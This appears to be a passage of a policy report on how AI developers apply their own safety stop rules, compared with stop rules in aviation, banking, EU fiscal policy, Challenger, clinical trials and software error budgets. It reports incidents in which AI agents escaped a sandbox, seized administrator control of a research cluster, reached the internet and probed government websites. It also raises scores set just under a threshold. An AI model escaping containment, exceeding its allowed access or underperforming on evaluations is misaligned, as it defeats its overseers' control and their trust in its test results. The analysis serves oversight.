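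But publicity cannot be the whole reason. OpenAI withdrew its long-running model when the public knew nothing about the problem. OpenAI says the September pause also began on the day of the escape, before the company had disclosed it, but the Associated Press linked that pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI agents had probed American government websites. Both the escape and the summer incidents could have contributed, since staff who knew about the earlier incidents would have had more reason to take a new escape seriously.

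Technical necessity is the best explanation for the July 20 stop. Agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster, and almost any company would disconnect computers that an intruder controlled, whatever its safety framework required. Technical necessity also explains why some Astra workloads waited until OpenAI could move them to secure systems, but not why OpenAI set such demanding security requirements or why it stopped unaffected training in September.

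Legal risk is the weakest explanation for the pauses themselves. OpenAI would have risked some legal trouble by ignoring a Critical finding, but California's fines are tiny compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Lawsuits from victims or the state could cost far more, and California's September subpoena must have made OpenAI more aware of that danger.

Securities law had a much clearer effect on disclosure. It led Anthropic to disclose the training delay in its prospectus a month before Amodei publicly presented it as an example of responsible development.

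Self-interest could also explain Anthropic's delay. Stolen model weights would give a competitor the company's most valuable asset, so a company about to sell $81 billion in shares would want to protect them even if it cared nothing for public safety. The same protection keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and hostile states, so the safety motive could still be sincere. But because safety and profit both favored the delay, it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if they conflicted. Its decision to hold back Mythos for about four months is better evidence, since keeping a finished model off the market reduces revenue.

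### Triggers that nobody declared

All these explanations concern pauses that a company chose to announce or had to disclose, so they leave out any case where a developer met a trigger and continued without telling anyone. If a developer met 20 triggers in a year, declared eight of them and paused after each of those eight, its public record would be perfect even though it had paused after only 40% of the triggers.

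Two such cases occurred at OpenAI in 2026. Staff saw a model reaching the internet in late May, and responders let an evaluation continue on June 27. Outsiders know about both only because the breach that followed led OpenAI to publish a report. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, OpenAI might have quietly repaired its server, and outsiders would not know that nobody acted on these two warnings.

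Capability thresholds have the same problem, and it is harder to detect because people may sincerely disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, about four months before Anthropic declared its main research threshold met. To find undeclared triggers, an evaluator would have to compare test results and alerts with the decisions that followed, including decisions to continue.

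## How stop rules have held in other fields

Outsiders cannot count how often an AI developer has met a trigger and ignored it. Aviation has better data, because aircraft record their speed, height and rate of descent on every approach. These records suggest that pilots continue about 97% of the unstable approaches in which the rules require them to abandon the landing. Banking, public finance, spaceflight, medicine and software also have stop rules, but few of them have such complete records.

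### Pilots who land anyway

A landing aircraft should be on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by the time it descends to a set height. If it isn't, the approach is "unstable", and most airlines require the pilots to go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing away and trying again. The pilots apply the rule themselves, shortly before touchdown.

In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) cited studies in which 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and 95% to 97% of the crews on those approaches landed anyway. At those rates, a million approaches would include 35,000 to 40,000 unstable ones, of which only 1,000 to 2,000 would lead to a go-around.

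These counts depend on what "unstable" means. Data from IATA, the airlines' trade association, showed only 10 to 15 unstable approaches per 1,000 flights in 2018 and 2019, according to FlightGlobal. Most airlines' rules require a go-around if one measurement is outside its limits, but some airlines' software flags an approach only if at least two are, so it misses some breaches. The exact compliance rate is therefore uncertain, but it is almost certainly low.

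To find out why, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. Those who had recently gone around from one unstable approach and landed from another were randomly assigned one of the two events to describe. Pilots describing a landing rated the risk at about 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those describing a go-around. Because the events were assigned randomly, the difference can't be due to one group being more cautious by nature. But pilots may remember a danger as smaller because they landed safely.

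Punishment for going around (abandoning a landing) doesn't seem to be the main problem. Depending on the group, only 3% to 7% of pilots said their company reprimanded crews for going around, while 43% to 50% said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Yet pilots who had landed that way reported little criticism afterwards. Colleagues may matter more, since pilots recalled somebody urging the crew to go around in 56% of the go-arounds, compared with 13% of the landings.

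Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has found that continuing an unstable approach to landing is becoming more common. Its *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) estimates that doing so makes an adverse event, most often a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times as likely. If the chance after a stable approach were 1 in 10,000, a pilot who broke the rule would still land without an adverse event 99 times out of 100, even at the upper estimate. The regulator warns that crews and airlines can mistake these good outcomes for evidence of safety and come to treat breaking the rule as normal.

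Pilots also have some reason to doubt the rule. They report that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, and Blajev and Curtis thought the existing criteria might require go-arounds when the risk of landing was very low. The British regulator therefore lets a captain continue, but expects the captain to have identified a specific hazard, other than schedule pressure or unease about the manoeuvre, that makes going around more dangerous.

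A couple of airlines told the project privately that their pilots complied nearly 100% of the time. No published data confirm this, but if it is true, pilots can follow the rule in ordinary commercial service. The project recommended automatic cockpit alerts, compliance targets, and a non-punitive follow-up of every unstable approach that ended in a landing. Investigators sometimes do this follow-up in public. Australia's transport safety bureau (ATSB) took less than four months to publish *Missed approach not conducted for unstable approach* (2025), its report on a Virgin Australia crew who landed at Sydney in June 2025 when they should have gone around.

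### Banks that ran out of capital

In 1991, Congress took away some of bank regulators' discretion after they had let many failing American savings banks stay open too long. Under a system called prompt corrective action, regulators must respond as a bank loses capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. A bank whose capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets must produce a plan to rebuild it. If a stricter measure of capital falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days. Other ratios and steps apply between those points.

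The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the first serious test of the triggers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined every bank that fell below them between January 2006 and September 2010. Its 2011 report, *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness*, gives these outcomes.

| What had happened by the end of the period | Banks |
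|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still short of capital or on the official list of problem banks | 223 |
| Merged or closed at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and on neither list | 30 |
| Total | 569 |

Another 25 banks failed without reaching a trigger. The system was meant to protect the fund that repays depositors, but all 270 banks that reached a trigger and then failed cost the fund money. Their median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 that never reached one. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the system had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

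Regulators had mostly done what the rule required. A review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that they had applied the system appropriately, but that its reliance on capital had limited what it could do. A bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad and it has recorded the losses, which may be too late. Nearly half of the failed banks had been short of capital for no more than two quarters before they failed.

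Other warning signs appeared earlier. From 2006, years before most of the failures, banks that later failed had a growing share of loans that borrowers weren't repaying. GAO built a model using such signs. For early 2008, the model's estimate of the chance of failure within a year averaged 20% for banks that would fail without reaching a trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks. More than 80% of the failed banks had also been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average. But when the law let regulators decide whether to act, they often did nothing or waited until the last few days before a bank failed.

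GAO had described the same problem in 1991. Its report *Bank Supervision* called capital a lagging indicator and found that regulators should have taken stronger action in 37 of 72 cases. It recommended a tripwire tied to specific unsafe practices. After the 2008 financial crisis, the inspectors general recommended raising the capital levels that trigger action. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, still listed this as unfinished in 2012. An opinion article in American Banker, *Clock's Running Out to Fix Prompt Corrective Action*, argued that later reforms had kept capital as the only trigger.

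An earlier trigger would also have restricted some banks that were going to recover. GAO's figures can't measure one likely benefit of the existing rule. FDIC officials said that banks hold extra capital to avoid the triggers, and a bank that avoided trouble this way would not be among the 569.

### Governments that judge one another

Members of the European Union have agreed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of national income, and to keep their debt below 60% or reduce it at a set pace. Later reforms added limits on spending and on the deficit adjusted for the economic cycle. When official statistics show that a country has broken a limit, the European Commission recommends what to do, but the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides.

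The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with all four EU fiscal rules. It ignores the many legal exceptions, so a country can fail the comparison without having broken the law. From 1998 to 2021, countries met the rules in slightly more than half of cases. Countries with debts above 90% of national income met them in about a third of cases, and those with debts below 60% in about two thirds.

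Compliance with the best-known limits was also misleading. In 2007, just before the financial crisis, more than 80% of countries met the deficit and debt rules, because a boom raises tax revenue and makes budgets look healthy. Far fewer met the rules designed to correct for booms. When governments were later allowed to miss two of the rules by up to 0.5% of national income, the average shortfall among countries that missed them settled at about 0.5%, apparently because governments had begun to treat the tolerance as part of the limit.

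The best-known failure to enforce the rules came in 2003. The Council had found excessive deficits in France and Germany and set deadlines for correcting them. After the deadlines passed, the Commission recommended that the Council declare both countries' efforts inadequate and order them to act. On November 25 the proposals fell short of the required majority of ministers' votes. The Council instead put both procedures on hold and adopted recommendations based on the two countries' own promises.

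The Commission sued in the European Court of Justice. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) annulled the Council's substitute because the Council could not invent its own way to suspend the procedure, or rewrite its recommendations without a proposal from the Commission. But the court also held that it could not review the failed vote, since the Council had made no decision. Ministers could therefore still stop the procedure by not producing enough votes to continue it.

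Ministers have a strong reason to be lenient, because voting to discipline another country makes it easier for others to discipline theirs. But some ministers in 2003 may sincerely have believed that cutting spending in a weak economy would do more harm. The argument about discretion has continued. In October 2025 the fiscal board criticised the Commission for having relaxed its surveillance the year before, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*. Five months later the board complained that the Commission was applying the rules too mechanically, Agence Europe reported.

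### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through the joint. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned NASA that the cold could keep the O-rings from sealing.

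Thiokol's engineers recommended in writing that NASA not launch below 53°F. According to the Online Ethics Center, Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, at first supported them but reversed his position during a conference call under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, describes company executives and the centre's project managers rejecting calls for a delay.

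The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the written recommendation against launching, or that the engineers still objected after their managers had reversed their position. The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

The 53°F limit was a recommendation made that evening, so launching below it did not break a rule written in advance. But NASA had written such a rule in 1985, when it placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters because of O-ring damage. It then waived the constraint six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. The commission found that managers at first did not see the danger in the faulty joint, then did not fix it, and finally accepted the risk of flying with it.

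The engineers also had little data, because shuttles had flown only 24 times. The people on the call concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which included a warm flight as well as the coldest one, so temperature looked less important than it was. The full record, though short, could have supported a decision to stop. It showed damage on all three launches below 61°F and on four of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that seven damaged flights would include all three of the coldest would have been only about 2%.

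### Trials that stop early

In a large medical trial, neither the patients nor their doctors usually know who is receiving the treatment. A monitoring board of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result therefore checks during the trial whether the treatment is dangerous, or so good that withholding it would be wrong. At planned intervals, the board examines results that the researchers can't see and compares them with limits set before the trial began. It then recommends whether to continue. The sponsor makes the final decision, but would find it hard to explain to patients or regulators why it had ignored the board.

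In a well-known American government trial of hormone therapy, part of the Women's Health Initiative, 16,608 women past menopause were given either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo. In 2000 and 2001 the trial's monitoring board saw more heart attacks, strokes and blood clots among women taking the hormones. These results hadn't crossed the limit for stopping, so the trial continued, but the board made sure the women were informed of them. In May 2002 the breast cancer results crossed their limit, and the board recommended stopping. The trial ended after following the women for an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

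The limits have to be strict because repeated checking raises the risk of false alarms. A researcher who tests a useless treatment once, using the usual 5% standard, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it has an effect. With five checks during the trial, each at 5%, that chance rises to about 14%. A common solution is to demand overwhelming evidence early and relax the standard later. With five checks, the first might require a result that chance would produce in about one in 200,000 trials, and the last a result it would produce in about one in 24.

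Trials that stop early because a treatment seems to work tend to exaggerate the benefit, since a run of good luck makes a trial more likely to stop. Researchers compared such trials with completed trials on the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. If the completed trials showed that a drug reduced deaths by 20%, a relative risk of 0.8, the stopped trials would show a relative risk of 0.57, a reduction of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

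Berry, Carlin and Connor replied that early stopping does not substantially bias estimates. Two of them worked for a company that designs trials of this kind, but their argument has merit. On average, chance inflates the results of trials that stop early and lowers the results of those that continue, so comparing the two groups overstates the error across all trials. A doctor who reads only about a trial that stopped early will still tend to expect too much from the drug.

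Stopping a trial early also deprives future patients of a more reliable answer. *Ethical issues in stopping randomized trials early because of apparent benefit* (Mueller, Montori and colleagues) describes how researchers may feel obliged to stop for the sake of the people in the trial. It is often impossible to check whether they were right to stop. The review *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit* found that published reports often left out relevant information about the decision. There is no good figure for how often sponsors follow their boards' recommendations.

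### Software teams and their error budgets

Some software companies limit how much a service may fail before its developers have to stop changing it. Google's engineers described this system, the error budget, in their 2016 book on running reliable services. If a service promises to work 99.9% of the time, it may be down for 0.1% of it, or about 40 minutes in four weeks. A faulty release that takes it down for 30 minutes leaves about ten. Once the budget is used up, the team releases only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

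The developers and reliability engineers agree on the target beforehand, and monitoring software measures the failures. The developers then don't have to argue over every release, and they can take risks as long as error budget remains. This gives them a reason to support the system, which few stop rules offer the people they restrict. In an example policy that Google's engineers later published, disagreements go to a senior executive.

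No regulator requires error budgets or the release freezes they trigger, and a company can waive a freeze when an important launch is due. Most of the evidence comes from engineers who use error budgets and recommend them. Teams that tried error budgets and dropped them have less reason to write about it, so the compliance rate is unknown and probably lower than those accounts suggest.

### Which features go with compliance

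The table compares the fields on five features that might explain why people follow a stop rule.

| Field | Can people observe the trigger? | Does it come before the danger? | Who decides? | What does stopping cost them? | Do breaches become visible? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go-arounds | Yes, on the instruments | Yes | The pilots | Delay and a demanding manoeuvre | To the airline, if it looks | Pilots follow it 3% to 5% of the time |
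| Bank capital | Yes, in quarterly accounts | Often too late | Regulators | Pressure from the bank, but no lost profit | Yes, if the bank fails | Regulators mostly took the required steps |
| EU deficits | Yes, in official statistics | Often too late | Other governments | Conflict, and a precedent against themselves | Yes | Countries met the limits about half the time |
| Challenger | Yes, but people disputed its meaning | Yes | Managers at NASA and its contractor | Delay and an unhappy customer | Only after the accident | Managers overrode the warning |
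| Medical trials | Yes, but only by the board | After some harm, before more | The sponsor, on the board's advice | Nothing for the board, a lost trial for the sponsor | Partly | Unknown overall, followed in the hormone trial |
| Error budgets | Yes, by software | After small failures, before larger ones | The team and its managers | Delayed features | Inside the company | Unknown |

Rules seem to hold better when the person who applies them loses little by stopping. Bank regulators and trial boards fit this pattern, as do the pilots, ministers and shuttle managers who did not stop. An observable trigger isn't enough, since the pilots and finance ministers who carried on had excellent ones. Public exposure isn't enough either, because everyone could see the French and German deficits. An early trigger may be harder to obey, since the evidence is weaker and stopping looks unnecessary. By the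 time a bank had almost no capital left, few people could argue for keeping it open, but closing it then saved little money.

This is weak evidence, because a pattern like the one for cost could easily arise by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each of the six fields had a particular feature, that feature would have a 2 in 64 chance, or about 3%, of matching the fields' success or failure perfectly in either direction. With five unrelated features, the chance that at least one would match perfectly is about 15%, and the chance that at least one would match in five or more of the six fields is about 71%.

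The fields are not a random sample either. Challenger is famous because the decision to launch ended in disaster, and few people remember the launches that NASA sensibly postponed. Only go-arounds and EU deficits have a measured compliance rate, and the two rates measure different things, since a finance ministry can miss a target because of a recession, while a pilot can nearly always go around.

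Comparisons within one field are better evidence because fewer other things differ. Some airlines report nearly perfect compliance, while pilots at other airlines ignore the same basic rule in similar aircraft. If those reports are accurate, the difference probably lies in how managers treat the rule. Bank regulators took the steps the law required but often failed to take earlier steps that it only allowed. EU countries that set up independent fiscal watchdogs before 2011 complied about 20 percentage points more often than those that did so later, though governments that already cared about their budgets may have been quicker to set one up.

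### How AI development compares

Like pilots, an AI developer's on-call staff have minutes to act on a warning that usually isn't followed by any harm, and stopping disrupts work that other people are waiting for. Airlines can learn from thousands of ignored warnings a year, whereas developers have published only a handful. But a developer can let software stop a research job, which is much safer than letting software break off a landing. It could also adopt the British rule for captains and let staff continue only if they can name a specific danger in stopping.

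After the crisis, bank regulators could compare 295 failed banks with thousands that survived. AI developers have no similar record of catastrophes to check their test scores against. A threshold that requires proof of a dangerous ability could lag as bank capital did. OpenAI avoided some of that delay in August when it restricted Astra on the grounds that it could not rule out Critical ability.

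The EU's experience is most relevant to proposals for shared limits. Developers would be poor judges of one another. They might be too lenient because each would expect to be judged in turn, as the ministers did in 2003, or too harsh because they compete for the same customers and could gain from a rival's pause. Developers might also aim to score just under a limit. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on a test with a limit of 50%, which may be a coincidence but is what one would expect from the European figures.

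Challenger is the closest match to frontier AI development in the number of past events. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the accident, but even if the chance of a loss had been 12% per flight, there would have been about a 5% chance of that record. A developer that has trained ten frontier models without a catastrophe has weaker evidence of safety, because even a 26% risk per model would leave about a 5% chance of that record. Each new model also differs from the last far more than one shuttle flight differed from another. In July 2026, as in 1986, the people in charge of the response lacked a crucial fact that others in the organisation knew.

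In medical trials, a board of outsiders sees the results first, and its advice to stop is hard to ignore. AI developers have no equivalent. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see a good deal, but the companies see it too, and no known agreement gives the evaluators a formal role in stopping a run. A trial also has a comparison group, so the board can tell how much harm the treatment has added. A developer can compare a new model only with its older models and its estimates of what people could do without AI.

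The statistics of early stopping also apply to AI developers. A developer is more likely to pause after a test that happened to go badly, so a later repeat will tend to go better even if the new safeguards do nothing. To avoid mistaking luck for progress, the developer should repeat the test several times before changing anything and compare later results with the average of those repeats.

Error budgets are most like AI safety frameworks in that a company restrains itself and can change its mind. They depend on frequent failures that do little damage, so nobody can set one for catastrophes. But a developer could set one for minor breaches, such as a model trying to use a forbidden tool. If it allowed five breaches per 10,000 runs and recorded eight, it would start no new runs until it had found out why. An escape from a sandbox would be too serious for a budget and should stop work every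 time.

The fields also differ in who can step in from outside. Aviation regulators can ground an airline, and bank regulators have to close a bank that has almost no capital left. NASA both ran the shuttle and judged whether it was safe to fly. American AI developers are closer to NASA's position. States can fine them for breaking their published frameworks, but no American regulator has a duty to stop a training run when a model crosses a threshold. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that is on the market and can fine one that refuses, but this power doesn't help much with a model still in training. Having a regulator also doesn't guarantee that stop rules are followed. Airlines are among the most closely regulated companies in the world, and their pilots still land from nearly every unstable approach.
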